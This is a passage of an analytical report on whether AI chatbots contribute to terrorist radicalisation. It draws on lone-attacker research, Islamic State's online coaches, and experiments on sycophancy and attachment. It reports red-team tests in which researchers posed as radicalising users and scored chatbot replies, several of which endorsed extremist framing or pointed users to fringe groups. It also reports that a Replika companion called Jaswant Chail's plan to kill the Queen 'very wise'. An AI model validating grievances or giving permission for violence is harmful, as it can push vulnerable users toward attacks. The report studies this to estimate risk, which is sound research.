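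| Changed attitudes rarely lead to action | No single factor | Hackenburg and colleagues, petition experiments | New sympathisers | Those who already agree and need only encouragement |

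## What other people contribute on the way to violence

Other people may introduce a future attacker to extremist ideas, confirm a grievance, offer belonging and status, give moral permission for violence, hold the person to a commitment, or give practical help. They may also restrain the person by objecting or calling the police. Studies that record only whether an attacker knew other extremists can't separate these contributions.

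### Why "lone" attackers are often socially connected

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. Many were socially isolated, but about half had met members of radical networks in person, and 35 per cent had been in touch with such networks online.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 lone attackers in more detail. Sixty-two per cent had contact with other extremists, 33 per cent socialised with leaders or authority figures in extremist groups, and 31 per cent had belonged to such a group. The two studies aren't independent, because 43 of the 55 cases came from the earlier 119. Schuurman and colleagues picked those 43 because plenty of information about them was available. Attackers with many contacts leave more witnesses, so these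 shares may be too high for lone attackers in general.

A "lone" attacker is someone who carried out an attack alone, whatever contact they had with others beforehand. O'Connor, Lindekilde and Malthaner, in *Radicalisation of 'lone actors'*, call this loneness "always relative and never absolute". Their earlier study of 30 attackers found that about half had been part of an extremist group or scene. One of them, a Danish man of Somali origin, had fought for the al-Shabaab militia in Somalia. He had to leave after an arrest in Kenya, withdrew from his contacts in Denmark and eventually decided to attack on his own. Others were still well connected when they attacked. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed Oklahoma City in 1995, was an active figure in American militia circles.

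The other half stayed on the edges of extremist groups. Some were too passive to join, and others were so difficult or unstable that the groups kept them at a distance. Aarhus University's *Lone Terrorists Not That Lonely* describes a similar pattern in about half of a larger set of 140 cases. According to ScienceNordic's *Lone-wolf terrorists can be tracked*, only three of those 140 had truly radicalised by themselves. Contact with extremists was therefore common, but for many it was brief or ended badly.

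### What attackers tell other people

Leakage means signs of an intended attack that the attacker lets others see or hear beforehand. Some researchers also count signs of extremist beliefs, which is one reason their figures differ so much. The table also includes results from the British defence think tank RUSI (2016).

| What lone attackers revealed beforehand | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist convictions | 86% | Schuurman and colleagues |
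| Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% | Gill, Horgan and Deckert |
| Intention to commit terrorism, known to family and friends | 64% | Gill, Horgan and Deckert |
| Suspicious and possibly violent activities | 58% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Either extreme views or an intention to act | 46% | RUSI |
| A wish to commit some unspecified attack | 33% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| A specific intention, such as killing a particular person | 26% | Schuurman and colleagues |

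Most lone attackers let someone know what they believed, but perhaps only a quarter revealed a specific plan. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues used police files and also found that other people usually knew something about the attacker's grievance, beliefs or intentions. Press reporting alone therefore can't explain the pattern.

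Who hears the leakage depends partly on the attacker's ideology. In RUSI's data, 45 per cent of leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18 per cent for right-wing attackers. Schuurman and colleagues found that attackers revealed specific intentions mostly offline but voiced vaguer wishes to cause harm equally often online and offline. Attackers typically talked about their extremist beliefs first and violence later, and usually began both before most of their practical preparation.

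### Islamic State's remote coaches

From about 2014, members of Islamic State used Twitter and encrypted messaging apps to coach sympathisers in the West whom they had never met. These coaches are the closest human precedent for a chatbot, which also converses at a distance. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass says that some lone attackers now turn to AI for similar support.

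*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, CTC Sentinel, 2017) uses court files and interviews to trace these coaches' American contacts. It calls them "virtual entrepreneurs" because few did only one job. Some chose targets and set out plans, but more often they encouraged people, put them in touch with other extremists or helped them travel. The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker living in Syria. Others were Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, also in Islamic State, and Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, known as Miski, an American in Somalia who supported the group.

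Coaches communicated with the plotters in at least eight (21 per cent) of the 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. They were also involved in six other cases, most of them about travelling to join the group. The 14 cases involved 19 people in the United States.

The share seems to have been higher in Europe, where a study by Petter Nesser and colleagues counted online instruction in 19 of 38 plots. But Mueller (2017) points out in *The Cybercoaching of Terrorists* (CTC Sentinel) that the study lists some of these cases only as "likely" or "possible" instruction.

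### The seven contributions

Introducing someone to extremist ideas requires the least personal contact. Schuurman and colleagues found that 78 per cent of their lone attackers had come across outside encouragement or justification for violence, but this included texts and videos that anyone could find. Mohamed Bailor Jalloh said he left the Virginia Army National Guard after hearing lectures by the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, according to *Old Dominion shooter was previously convicted of Islamic State ties* (Sisak and Riddle, 2026). Several of the coached Americans had extremist ideas before they met a coach. Elton Simpson, for example, had tried to join al-Shabaab in 2009, years before his contact with Hussain and Miski.

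Those two coaches did confirm Simpson's grievance. In April 2015 he complained on Twitter about a contest in Garland, Texas, for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad. Miski shared the complaint and told Americans to follow the example of the men who had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. A week later, Simpson and a friend opened fire outside the contest. Simpson was already angry, so Miski's main contribution was to agree with him and connect the anger to a violent act. No study measures how much difference such agreement makes. The correlation of 0.30 between peers and radical behaviour reflects everything that peers do, including agreeing.

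A few messages may be enough to give someone a sense of belonging and status. Justin Sullivan, a shy 18-year-old in North Carolina, spent his time alone in his room and dreamed of founding "The Islamic State of North America". When Sullivan told Hussain that his first operation was coming soon, Hussain asked for a video. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think Hussain gave Sullivan the reassurance and comradeship he needed. Mueller thinks the request for a video may have been almost the only coaching Sullivan received. Both could be right, because a lonely teenager might value even a short reply from a famous fighter.

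Some people ask for moral permission before an attack. In 2015 Munther Omar Saleh, from New York, asked Hussain whether his friend Fareed Mumuni could attack the police and deliberately die doing so. Hussain replied that he could if he had no other way to fight them. When FBI agents came to search Mumuni's home, he tried repeatedly to stab one of them, whose body armour stopped the knife. Schuurman and colleagues argue that hearing others call violence acceptable helps people overcome their moral objections, especially when it comes from someone they look up to. They base this on general research into social learning and crime rather than on a measured effect among attackers. Saleh's question shows that permission mattered to the plotters, but we can't tell from it whether a refusal would have stopped them.

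Al-Sudani put pressure on Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old from Rochester, New York, who wanted to join Islamic State in Libya. He told Lutchman to prove himself first by carrying out an attack at home, promised to vouch for him afterwards, and asked for a video pledging allegiance. Recording such a pledge makes it harder to back out. The FBI arrested Lutchman immediately after he recorded his.

Such pressure seems to be rare among lone attackers, since Schuurman and colleagues found outside pressure or guidance to attack in only two of their 55 cases. It is probably more common in groups, whose members can hold each other to a plan. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) studied 143 attackers and found that 30 per cent of those acting alone completed their attack, compared with 40 per cent of those in pairs and 41 per cent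 of those in groups. The gap is modest for a sample of this size, and it could reflect shared skills as much as shared resolve.

Among the lone attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied, 16 per cent had practical help with planning and 29 per cent had help with preparation. Al-Sudani arranged for Jalloh to receive $700 and introduced him to a possible accomplice. Money from a group might also make someone more willing to act, by showing that the group takes them seriously.

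Other people can also restrain someone who is moving towards violence. Sullivan's father called the emergency services after his son began destroying Buddha statues. An undercover FBI employee then contacted Sullivan online, and the FBI arrested him before he could attack. Six months before the call, Sullivan had murdered an elderly neighbour for reasons that remain unclear.

Studies of attackers greatly understate how often friends and relatives prevent violence, because they leave out anyone who was talked out of it early on. A high rate of leakage, where attackers reveal their plans to others beforehand, therefore doesn't show that friends and relatives seldom stop anyone. Schuurman and Carthy's comparison offers some indirect evidence that they do stop people, because extremists who didn't take part in attacks were more likely than those who did to have raised children while radicalised.

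### How the coached plots ended

Mueller reviewed seven of the eight American plots. He left out the case of Jalil Aziz, a Pennsylvania man who mainly ran propaganda accounts and helped would-be fighters contact the coaches.

| Plotters | What the coach did | How the plot ended |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Nadir Soofi, Texas | Encouraged Simpson | Police shot both men dead; a guard was injured |
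| Usaamah Rahim and two others, New England | Gave instructions to kill the contest's organiser | Rahim decided to attack police instead, and officers shot him dead |
| Munir Abdulkader, Ohio | Set out a plan for an attack | The FBI arrested him after he bought a rifle in a sting |
| Saleh and Mumuni, New York | Gave permission for a suicide attack | Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent during a search; both pleaded guilty |
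| Sullivan, North Carolina | Encouraged him and asked for a video | His father alerted the authorities, and the FBI arrested him |
| Lutchman, New York | Told him to prove himself and gave advice | The FBI arrested him; his three accomplices all worked for it |
| Jalloh, Virginia | Sent money and introduced an accomplice | The accomplice was an FBI informant; the FBI arrested him |

When Mueller wrote in 2017, nobody had died in these plots except some of the plotters. He concluded that the coaches added little to the plots and had little control over the people they coached, who were often careless, incapable or troubled. Rahim, for example, dropped the target he had discussed with Hussain because he didn't want to wait. In Europe, Mueller found only one killing in which coaching clearly played a substantial part, the murder of an elderly priest in northern France.

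Coaching also made some plots easier to discover. Coaches and sympathisers usually had to find each other on public platforms, where the FBI was also looking for them. In five of the seven plots, an FBI informant or undercover agent was in contact with the plotters, and the coaches believed the FBI's people were genuine supporters. The FBI's involvement makes the coaches' own influence harder to judge. A few days before the Garland attack, for instance, an undercover agent urged one of the attackers to "Tear up Texas".

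Jalloh left prison in 2024. In March 2026 he walked into a classroom at Old Dominion University in Virginia, asked whether it was a class for trainee military officers, and opened fire. He killed the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, and wounded two students before others in the class killed him. Old Dominion University's *Post-Action Review* (2026) found that nobody had told the university about his terrorism conviction.

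Counting foiled plots as harmless would therefore have been a mistake in this case. It is much less clear how much al-Sudani contributed to the killing, since he had been dead for almost ten years. In 2016 Jalloh told the informant he was thinking of an attack like the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. Prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memorandum that his only misgiving seemed to be that he might waver at the critical moment. He may have needed someone to strengthen his resolve then, but he evidently did not need al-Sudani to carry out the killing in 2026.

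### Whether the contacts made a difference

People often seek out others who already share their views, and this selection may explain some of these contacts, as it does with extremist videos. The coached cases fit this explanation. Abdulkader had supported Islamic State on Twitter for months before he approached Hussain, and Lutchman found al-Sudani's contact details in one of the group's publications.

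Many people in the general population also know an extremist. *The Base Rate Study*, which compared the general population with lone attackers, found that 22.6 per cent of the public knew of someone else's extremist ideology. This isn't the same as the contact that Schuurman and colleagues recorded for 62 per cent of the attackers they studied, but it shows that the rate among the public isn't zero.

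For groups, there is some evidence that the relationships came before the extremism. *Grassroots community actors leading the way* reports Marc Sageman's finding that people joined jihadist groups through existing friendships. Research on political activism has similarly found that people often join a movement through friends before their own views become radical. Those friendships can't have formed because of shared extremism, although the friends may have had other things in common that made violence more likely.

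Even when the beliefs came first, other people can affect whether someone acts on them. Schuurman and colleagues distinguish what first interests a person in violence from what keeps them motivated until the attack. A coach who contributes nothing to the beliefs may still help maintain the motivation. But coaching doesn't always work. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota refused when Hussain and another coach asked him to carry out an attack. Nobody knows how many others refused or stopped replying, so the eight plots can't show how often coaching succeeds.

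It also matters whether a plotter could have found another coach. Airstrikes and other operations killed four of the most influential coaches in 2015 and 2016, and a fifth was in custody. The number of American plots with a known coach fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016. The drop suggests coaches were hard to replace, but Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens warn that details of recent cases take time to reach the courts. Sympathisers may also have kept plotting without a coach.

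Abdulkader and Lutchman are the strongest evidence that coaches changed what people did, because both wanted to go abroad until a coach turned them towards an attack at home. If only these two plots depended on coaching, it added two plots in three years to the 36 that would have happened anyway. If all eight coached plots depended on it, it added eight to 30, an increase of about 27 per cent. Coaching may also have added none, since both men might have turned to violence at home once they realised they couldn't leave.

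## Which of these contributions a chatbot could supply

Experiments with people show that users can become attached to a chatbot and that a chatbot can make someone more certain of an opinion. The evidence that a chatbot might give moral permission for violence comes almost entirely from what chatbots wrote to researchers. The idea that a chatbot could give someone status, or hold them to a promise to attack, is still conjecture. An estimate should treat these three grades of evidence differently, because only the experiments measure effects on people.

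### What researchers learn by posing as users

Most of the evidence on how chatbots handle extremism comes from researchers who pose as users. In a test that ISD published in July 2026, Dukić and colleagues held 18 conversations with each of ten systems, two for each combination of three themes and three stages of radicalisation. They posed as someone who was curious about extremist ideas, already convinced by them, or keen to act on them. Each conversation had ten prompts. The first two were fixed, but the analysts could improvise the rest, and they pressed harder where a model had accepted a harmful claim.

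They scored each reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as high-risk, meaning that the reply at least clearly endorsed harmful beliefs or hostility.

| System | Type | Replies | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | General-purpose | 360 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI | General-purpose | 540 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 180 | 14 (7.8%) |
| Character.ai | Companion | 180 | 5 (2.8%) |
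| Replika | Companion | 180 | 6 (3.3%) |
| Nomi | Companion | 180 | 22 (12.2%) |
| Arya | Fringe | 180 | 162 (90%) |

Arya belongs to Gab, a fringe social network that far-right extremists use. The other nine systems are mainstream, and about 3% of their replies (54 of 1,620) were high-risk.

The three companions gave high-risk replies about three times as often as the mainstream general-purpose systems (6.1 per cent against 1.9 per cent). But products of the same type differed even more, and Nomi and Gemini gave 36 of the 54 high-risk replies. The analysts had set up the companions as loyal, "edgy" friends who wouldn't judge the user, so some of the difference between companions and general-purpose systems may come from those settings.

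Risk scores also rose during the conversations. The mainstream systems' average rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth, and Nomi's rose from 1.4 to 2.9. Someone who confides in a companion for months will write far more than ten prompts, and nobody knows whether the scores keep rising after the tenth.

These figures give only a rough idea of how often a chatbot takes the extremist side once the subject has come up, and they represent persistent users better than casual ones. They don't measure any effect on a person, because the analysts didn't believe what they typed.

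In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) replaced the human user with a model playing 3,309 characters based on real survey respondents, while a second model tried to make each character's beliefs more extreme. Reinforcing a belief that already mattered to the character worked better than promoting one that didn't, which fits the worry about sycophancy. But the characters were so easily led that they became more willing to go to war even over unimportant beliefs, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Real people are unlikely to react like that, so the estimate can't use numbers from this study.

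### Introducing someone to extremist ideas

The conspiracy-theory experiments with human participants are evidence that a chatbot can make a false theory more believable. However, the chatbot was instructed to do this, and the theories weren't necessarily extremist.

Hall tried what he calls "terrorist chatbots", which anyone can find online. Their makers present them as fun or satirical, but he found that they would promote terrorism. Even these mostly follow the user's lead, and one playing Osama bin Laden will also give a recipe for lemon sponge. Dukić and colleagues conclude instead that the model's design matters more than the prompt. The chatbot Arya, for example, often added conspiracy claims that the analyst hadn't mentioned.

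The two findings are compatible, because all of the ISD prompts were about extremist themes. The user's question largely determines whether extremism comes up, and the model's design determines how the chatbot answers. Arya has been in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026, although both companies banned Gab's social media app in 2017. But people who download Arya probably lean towards Gab's views already, so much of what they read will be familiar.

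A chatbot can also direct a user to other people. Dukić and colleagues found nine replies from mainstream chatbots that pointed the user to fringe groups or encouraged him to start one. Eight of the nine were in conversations about women. Arya gave 45 such replies. If a user followed the suggestion, the group could supply the belonging, status and pressure that the chatbot couldn't. Nobody has tested whether users follow these suggestions, and a search engine would give them many of the same groups' names.

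### Confirming a grievance

A chatbot can agree with a person's views, and researchers have tested this contribution on people more than any other. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and one with a disagreeable chatbot did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

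One-sided facts caused the change in views, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that only sympathises with a grievance may therefore strengthen it less than one that supplies reasons for it. In the ISD test, 39 per cent of the replies that offered counterarguments also validated the user's feelings, so validation alone does not show that a reply is dangerous.

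Personal quarrels may resemble grievances more than political topics do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds considered themselves more in the right than people who used a non-sycophantic version. The effect was about twice as large in a separate experiment in which 804 people read a single reply about an invented dilemma.

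The size of that effect depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. In the experiment with invented dilemmas, the comparison chatbot agreed with most people that the user was in the wrong, so part of the gap may come from criticism making users less sure of themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Among 1,099 people who discussed conflicts, the sycophantic version didn't lead users to blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

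Even so, neither experiment compared a conversation with an ordinary chatbot to no conversation, which is the comparison that matters for uplift. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

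The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic moderated views less, but it didn't push people further apart than having no conversation did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent thought the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

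The most likely explanation is that even a slanted reply contains things people hadn't considered. A man who blames migrants for his high rent might learn from a flattering chatbot that his city has hardly built any homes. If he asked Arya, he might hear only about migrants. Decisions about money are also less tied to most people's identity than grievances are. But the political experiments had similar results. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect in them, and that only models made more sycophantic or more disagreeable sometimes did.

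Theoretical models differ on the effect of chatbot flattery. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot leads even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. The user proposes a hunch, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version. In another model, by Conlon and Schwardmann, users who expect flattery allow for it, so the amount of flattery makes no difference. People who use AI less often may not know how much to allow for. In the experiment, their opposing choices converged less than those of frequent users.

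*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested the risk of false confidence on 557 people who tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research on this kind of puzzle as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. A wrong guess about a rule is very different from a false belief about an ethnic group, but the two could form in a similar way.

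How often a chatbot confirms a grievance depends on the product. In the ISD test, Nomi and Replika accepted the user's framing without challenge in more than 40 per cent of replies. Gemini did so in 24 per cent, and ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok in 3 to 7 per cent. For most mainstream chatbots, the average effect of confirming a grievance could be zero or even slightly protective. A small increase in risk is more plausible for companion chatbots and those built to take one side. No experiment has included people with a violent grievance.

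### Attachment and belonging

The best evidence on attachment comes from two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

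The researchers changed the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who used the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on separation distress (sadness when a conversation ended), 10 points higher on feeling understood, and nearly 3 points higher on reliance, which includes acting on the chatbot's advice. But four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

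People found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, but became sadder about parting from them. Giving people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one led about one additional person in every 23 to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Participants still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, although the relationship-seeking versions moved their ratings 14 points towards "friend".

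This shows that some people become attached to chatbots, but not that attachment makes them easier to radicalise. The trials measured how people felt about the chatbot, not whether they adopted its opinions. They also sampled the general public, few of whom are as isolated as Justin Sullivan, the teenager encouraged by an Islamic State coach.

People may become attached to chatbots that aren't designed as companions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a plain chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companion. These people had already formed such relationships, so the result may not apply to others. But it suggests that a ban on companion apps wouldn't stop their users from becoming attached to other chatbots.

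Attachment to one chatbot is also different from belonging to a group. Hall worries about a closed loop between a chatbot and a lonely user, and adds that many chatbots together could simulate a supportive network and give the user a sense of group belonging. The attachment trials provide some evidence for the closed loop, but there is none so far for the simulated group.

### Moral permission

The ISD conversations in which the pretend user wanted to act are the closest test of whether chatbots give moral permission. Dukić and colleagues expected stronger safeguards at this stage but didn't find them. The mainstream systems gave 19 high-risk replies out of 540, compared with 23 when the user was only curious. Nine replies were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome. A fifth of the replies at this stage had a milder fault, in that they mainly accepted the user's framing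 without challenging it.

No system suggested or encouraged violence outright, and even Arya recommended legal means. But 26 of Arya's replies encouraged the user to prepare for armed conflict or form a vigilante group. Outside the laboratory, a companion chatbot told the Windsor Castle intruder that his purpose was wise, so at least one product has given a user something close to permission.

Nobody has measured whether such replies make people more willing to use violence. The nearest substitute is the personal-quarrel experiments, which show that a chatbot can leave people more convinced that they were right to, for example, cancel on a friend. But most people object much more strongly to killing.

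The value of permission also depends on who gives it. Munther Omar Saleh asked for permission from a coach in Islamic State, the group that the plotters supported. A chatbot can quote the same texts but doesn't have the same authority. But people in the political experiments considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased, and someone who thinks a chatbot is impartial may take its agreement more seriously than a friend's.

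### Status, pressure and shared risk

The case against treating chatbots as recruiters is that they can't offer status, share a risk or apply real peer pressure. Unlike Islamic State's coaches, a chatbot has no reputation that could raise a user's status, and it can't offer him a place in a movement. It can't risk prison alongside him or think less of him for backing out. If he has second thoughts, he can close the app without his friends finding out what he promised.

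Evidence on what people want from chatbots partly supports this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to rate the support they would want in a personal difficulty. People wanted recognition and encouragement much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.64 SD), but they wanted practical advice equally from both. In a later experiment, however, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one on this kind of encouragement. A user may therefore accept esteem from a chatbot without having sought it.

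The coached plots suggest another weakness in the argument. Emanuel Lutchman's accomplices all worked for the FBI, so they shared none of his risk, but he thought they did. Comradeship can evidently affect a plotter as long as he believes in it. A chatbot might have the same effect on a plotter who took it for a real fighter, whereas the chatbots in the trials were openly artificial.

Hall mentions a related but speculative theory, in which chatbots question people online and pass the promising ones to human recruiters. But he also speculates that groups such as al-Qaeda, which value authentic messages from their leaders, may avoid machine-made ones.

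There is some evidence that chatbots can prompt small actions. In the petition experiments, chatbots persuaded people to sign straight away, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with a sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to act on its advice. Neither result shows that a chatbot can hold someone to a dangerous plan for weeks while their resolve weakens. Most chatbots also wait for the user to write first, so people can easily avoid them.

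This objection is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot has the same effect as a human coach, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk. Most lone attackers acted without this kind of pressure, so a chatbot that can't apply it would still have most of its potential influence on them. The objection matters more for groups.

A chatbot also can't supply money or accomplices, as some coaches did. At most, it could direct the user to people who might.

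Hall also raises a broader objection that he calls plausible. It holds that terrorists will use generative AI as they have used vans, and that the absence of attacks that relied on it could mean people are exaggerating the danger. He adds that the internet contains a lot of harmful content but leads to little terrorism, and asks why AI should be any different. Part of the answer is that a chatbot, unlike a web page, replies to its user. But his comparison still shows how rarely exposure leads to violence. When he wrote, he knew of only one case in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed an attack plan with the attacker.

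### Losing the people who would object

A chatbot could also add to the danger without saying anything extreme if it took the place of people who would have objected. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

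People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. That measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so it doesn't mean that their relationships suffered. About six in ten participants were married, dating or living with a partner, so the trial is a poor guide to people with few contacts.

In a larger trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or talked to one of three chatbots about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

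Measuring time spent together may miss a chatbot's effect on close relationships. In another of the team's experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to talk about it with someone close to them (0.26 SD) and expected that making that person understand would take more effort. A man might still have lunch with his brother every Sunday but stop mentioning his grievance. Nobody has tested whether people do drop the subject, or how long the reluctance lasts.

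### Replacing a contact or reaching someone who had none

An invented example shows how much it matters whom the user would otherwise have confided in. Suppose 100,000 people with a violent grievance confide only in a chatbot. The attack rates in the table are far higher than real ones.

| Without the chatbot they would have confided in | People | Attacks without the chatbot | Attacks with it | Difference |
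|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another extremist | 10,000 | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| A friend who would object | 30,000 | 15 | 36 | +21 |
| Nobody | 60,000 | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Total | 100,000 | 95 | 120 | +25 |

In this example the chatbot is only slightly worse than having nobody to talk to, and better than an extremist friend. It still adds 25 attacks, mostly because 30,000 people no longer hear any objections. If those people also talked to their friends, and the chatbot then had no effect on them, the increase would fall to four. In the three-week trial, people spent as much time with others as before, which supports the lower figure. But they had less need to discuss a problem, which supports a figure in between.

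Many potential attackers may belong in the "nobody" row. In the study of 55 lone attackers, 38 per cent had no known contact with other extremists, although some of that group had family or friends. Many people also use chatbots for company or support. Before the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Hardly any of these participants would have had a violent grievance.

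The table below shows how the estimate should treat each contribution. "Replaces" means that the user would otherwise have received that contribution from an extremist, except in the last row, where it means that the chatbot takes the place of someone who would have objected.

| Contribution | Evidence that a chatbot can supply it | Effect if it replaces a human contact | Effect if the user had no such contact |
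|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist ideas | Shown in people, for conspiracy theories and with instructions to mislead | About zero | Small increase, if the user wouldn't have found the ideas elsewhere |
| Confirming a grievance | Shown in people, for politics and quarrels; ordinary chatbots may moderate views instead | About zero, or a decrease | From a slight decrease to a small increase |
| Attachment | Shown in people, but not as a cause of extremist views | Unknown; probably a decrease | No separate increase; may strengthen the other effects |
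| Belonging to a group | Conjectured | Decrease | None for now |
| Status | Conjectured | Decrease | None for now |
| Moral permission | Shown only in model outputs | Probably a decrease, since the chatbot has less authority | From zero to a large increase for the few who are close to acting |
| Pressure to act | Conjectured | Decrease | None for now |
| Money and accomplices | Conjectured, and only by directing the user to other people | Decrease | None for now |
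| Loss of people who would object | Reduced need to talk shown in people; reduced contact not found | Increase | None, because there was nobody to lose |

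## What to infer from attackers who used chatbots

Court files and news reports about attackers who used chatbots are the most direct evidence available of what chatbots contribute to real plots. A close reading of a single case can show whether a chatbot had any chance to change the attacker's beliefs or strengthen an intention. But no list of such cases, however long, can show how much violence chatbots cause, because many attackers would have used chatbots even if the chatbots had no effect on them.

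### Five questions to ask about a case

1. When did the extremist belief appear, and when did the intention to attack? The two can be years apart, and a chatbot that came too late to affect the belief may still have affected the intention. Purchases, applications and searches have dates, so they are better evidence than an attacker's memory.
2. When did the person start using the chatbot? It can't have caused anything that happened earlier.
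3. What did the chatbot write? The whole record matters, including any objections, because prosecutors and reporters tend to quote the worst line. Replies that changed a belief, replies that encouraged an act and replies that helped with planning need separate treatment.
4. What other influences were there? These include other extremists, propaganda, illness and personal setbacks, and also anyone the person might have confided in if there had been no chatbot.
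5. Would the person probably have attacked without the chatbot? The answer is a judgement, and it should be a probability rather than a yes or no.

The last answer determines how much a case adds to the uplift. If there was an 80 per cent chance of the same attack without the chatbot, the case adds 0.2 attacks. Ten such cases would add two attacks, even though all ten attackers used a chatbot.

An attacker's own account can overstate or understate the chatbot's influence. A defendant may gain from blaming the chatbot. But *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) suggests that people may mistake views they formed with a chatbot for their own, because it reflects their language and reasoning back to them. If so, some attackers would sincerely deny a real influence.

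### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Chail, aged 19, in a private part of the Windsor Castle grounds with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) is the fullest public account, written by the judge after he heard six days of psychiatric evidence.

| Date | What Chail did |
|---|---|
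| 2018 | Visited Amritsar and, by his account, became angry about the massacre of 1919 |
| Early 2021 | Conceived the plan to kill the Queen; applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get close to her |
| September 2021 | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow |
| 2 December | Joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai |
| 17 December | Told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen |
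| 25 December | Entered the castle grounds and surrendered |

Chail gave several dates for the start of his plan, all of them before he joined Replika. He wrote in his journal that he had been planning since he was at school, but he also mentioned removing the parts in which he had lied. He told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, and he told a psychiatrist who treated him that he had planned for two or three months. Hilliard concluded that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Sarai therefore did not give him the grievance or the original intention.

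Chail used the chatbot for only 23 days before he went to the castle, but Varga puts the total at roughly 5,000 messages, or more than 200 a day. People in the attachment trials chatted for a few minutes a day, so those trials are a poor guide to such heavy use.

Much of what Sarai wrote was encouraging. Chail asked whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin. When he later asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. It called his purpose "very wise" and told him he could succeed "even if she's at Windsor" (The Journal, 2023). When he asked on 22 December whether he could act earlier than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right.

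Sarai also objected when Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, replying that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told a psychiatrist that this reunion was "quite a big motivating factor". The chatbot may therefore have encouraged him as much by offering a future together as by approving of the killing.

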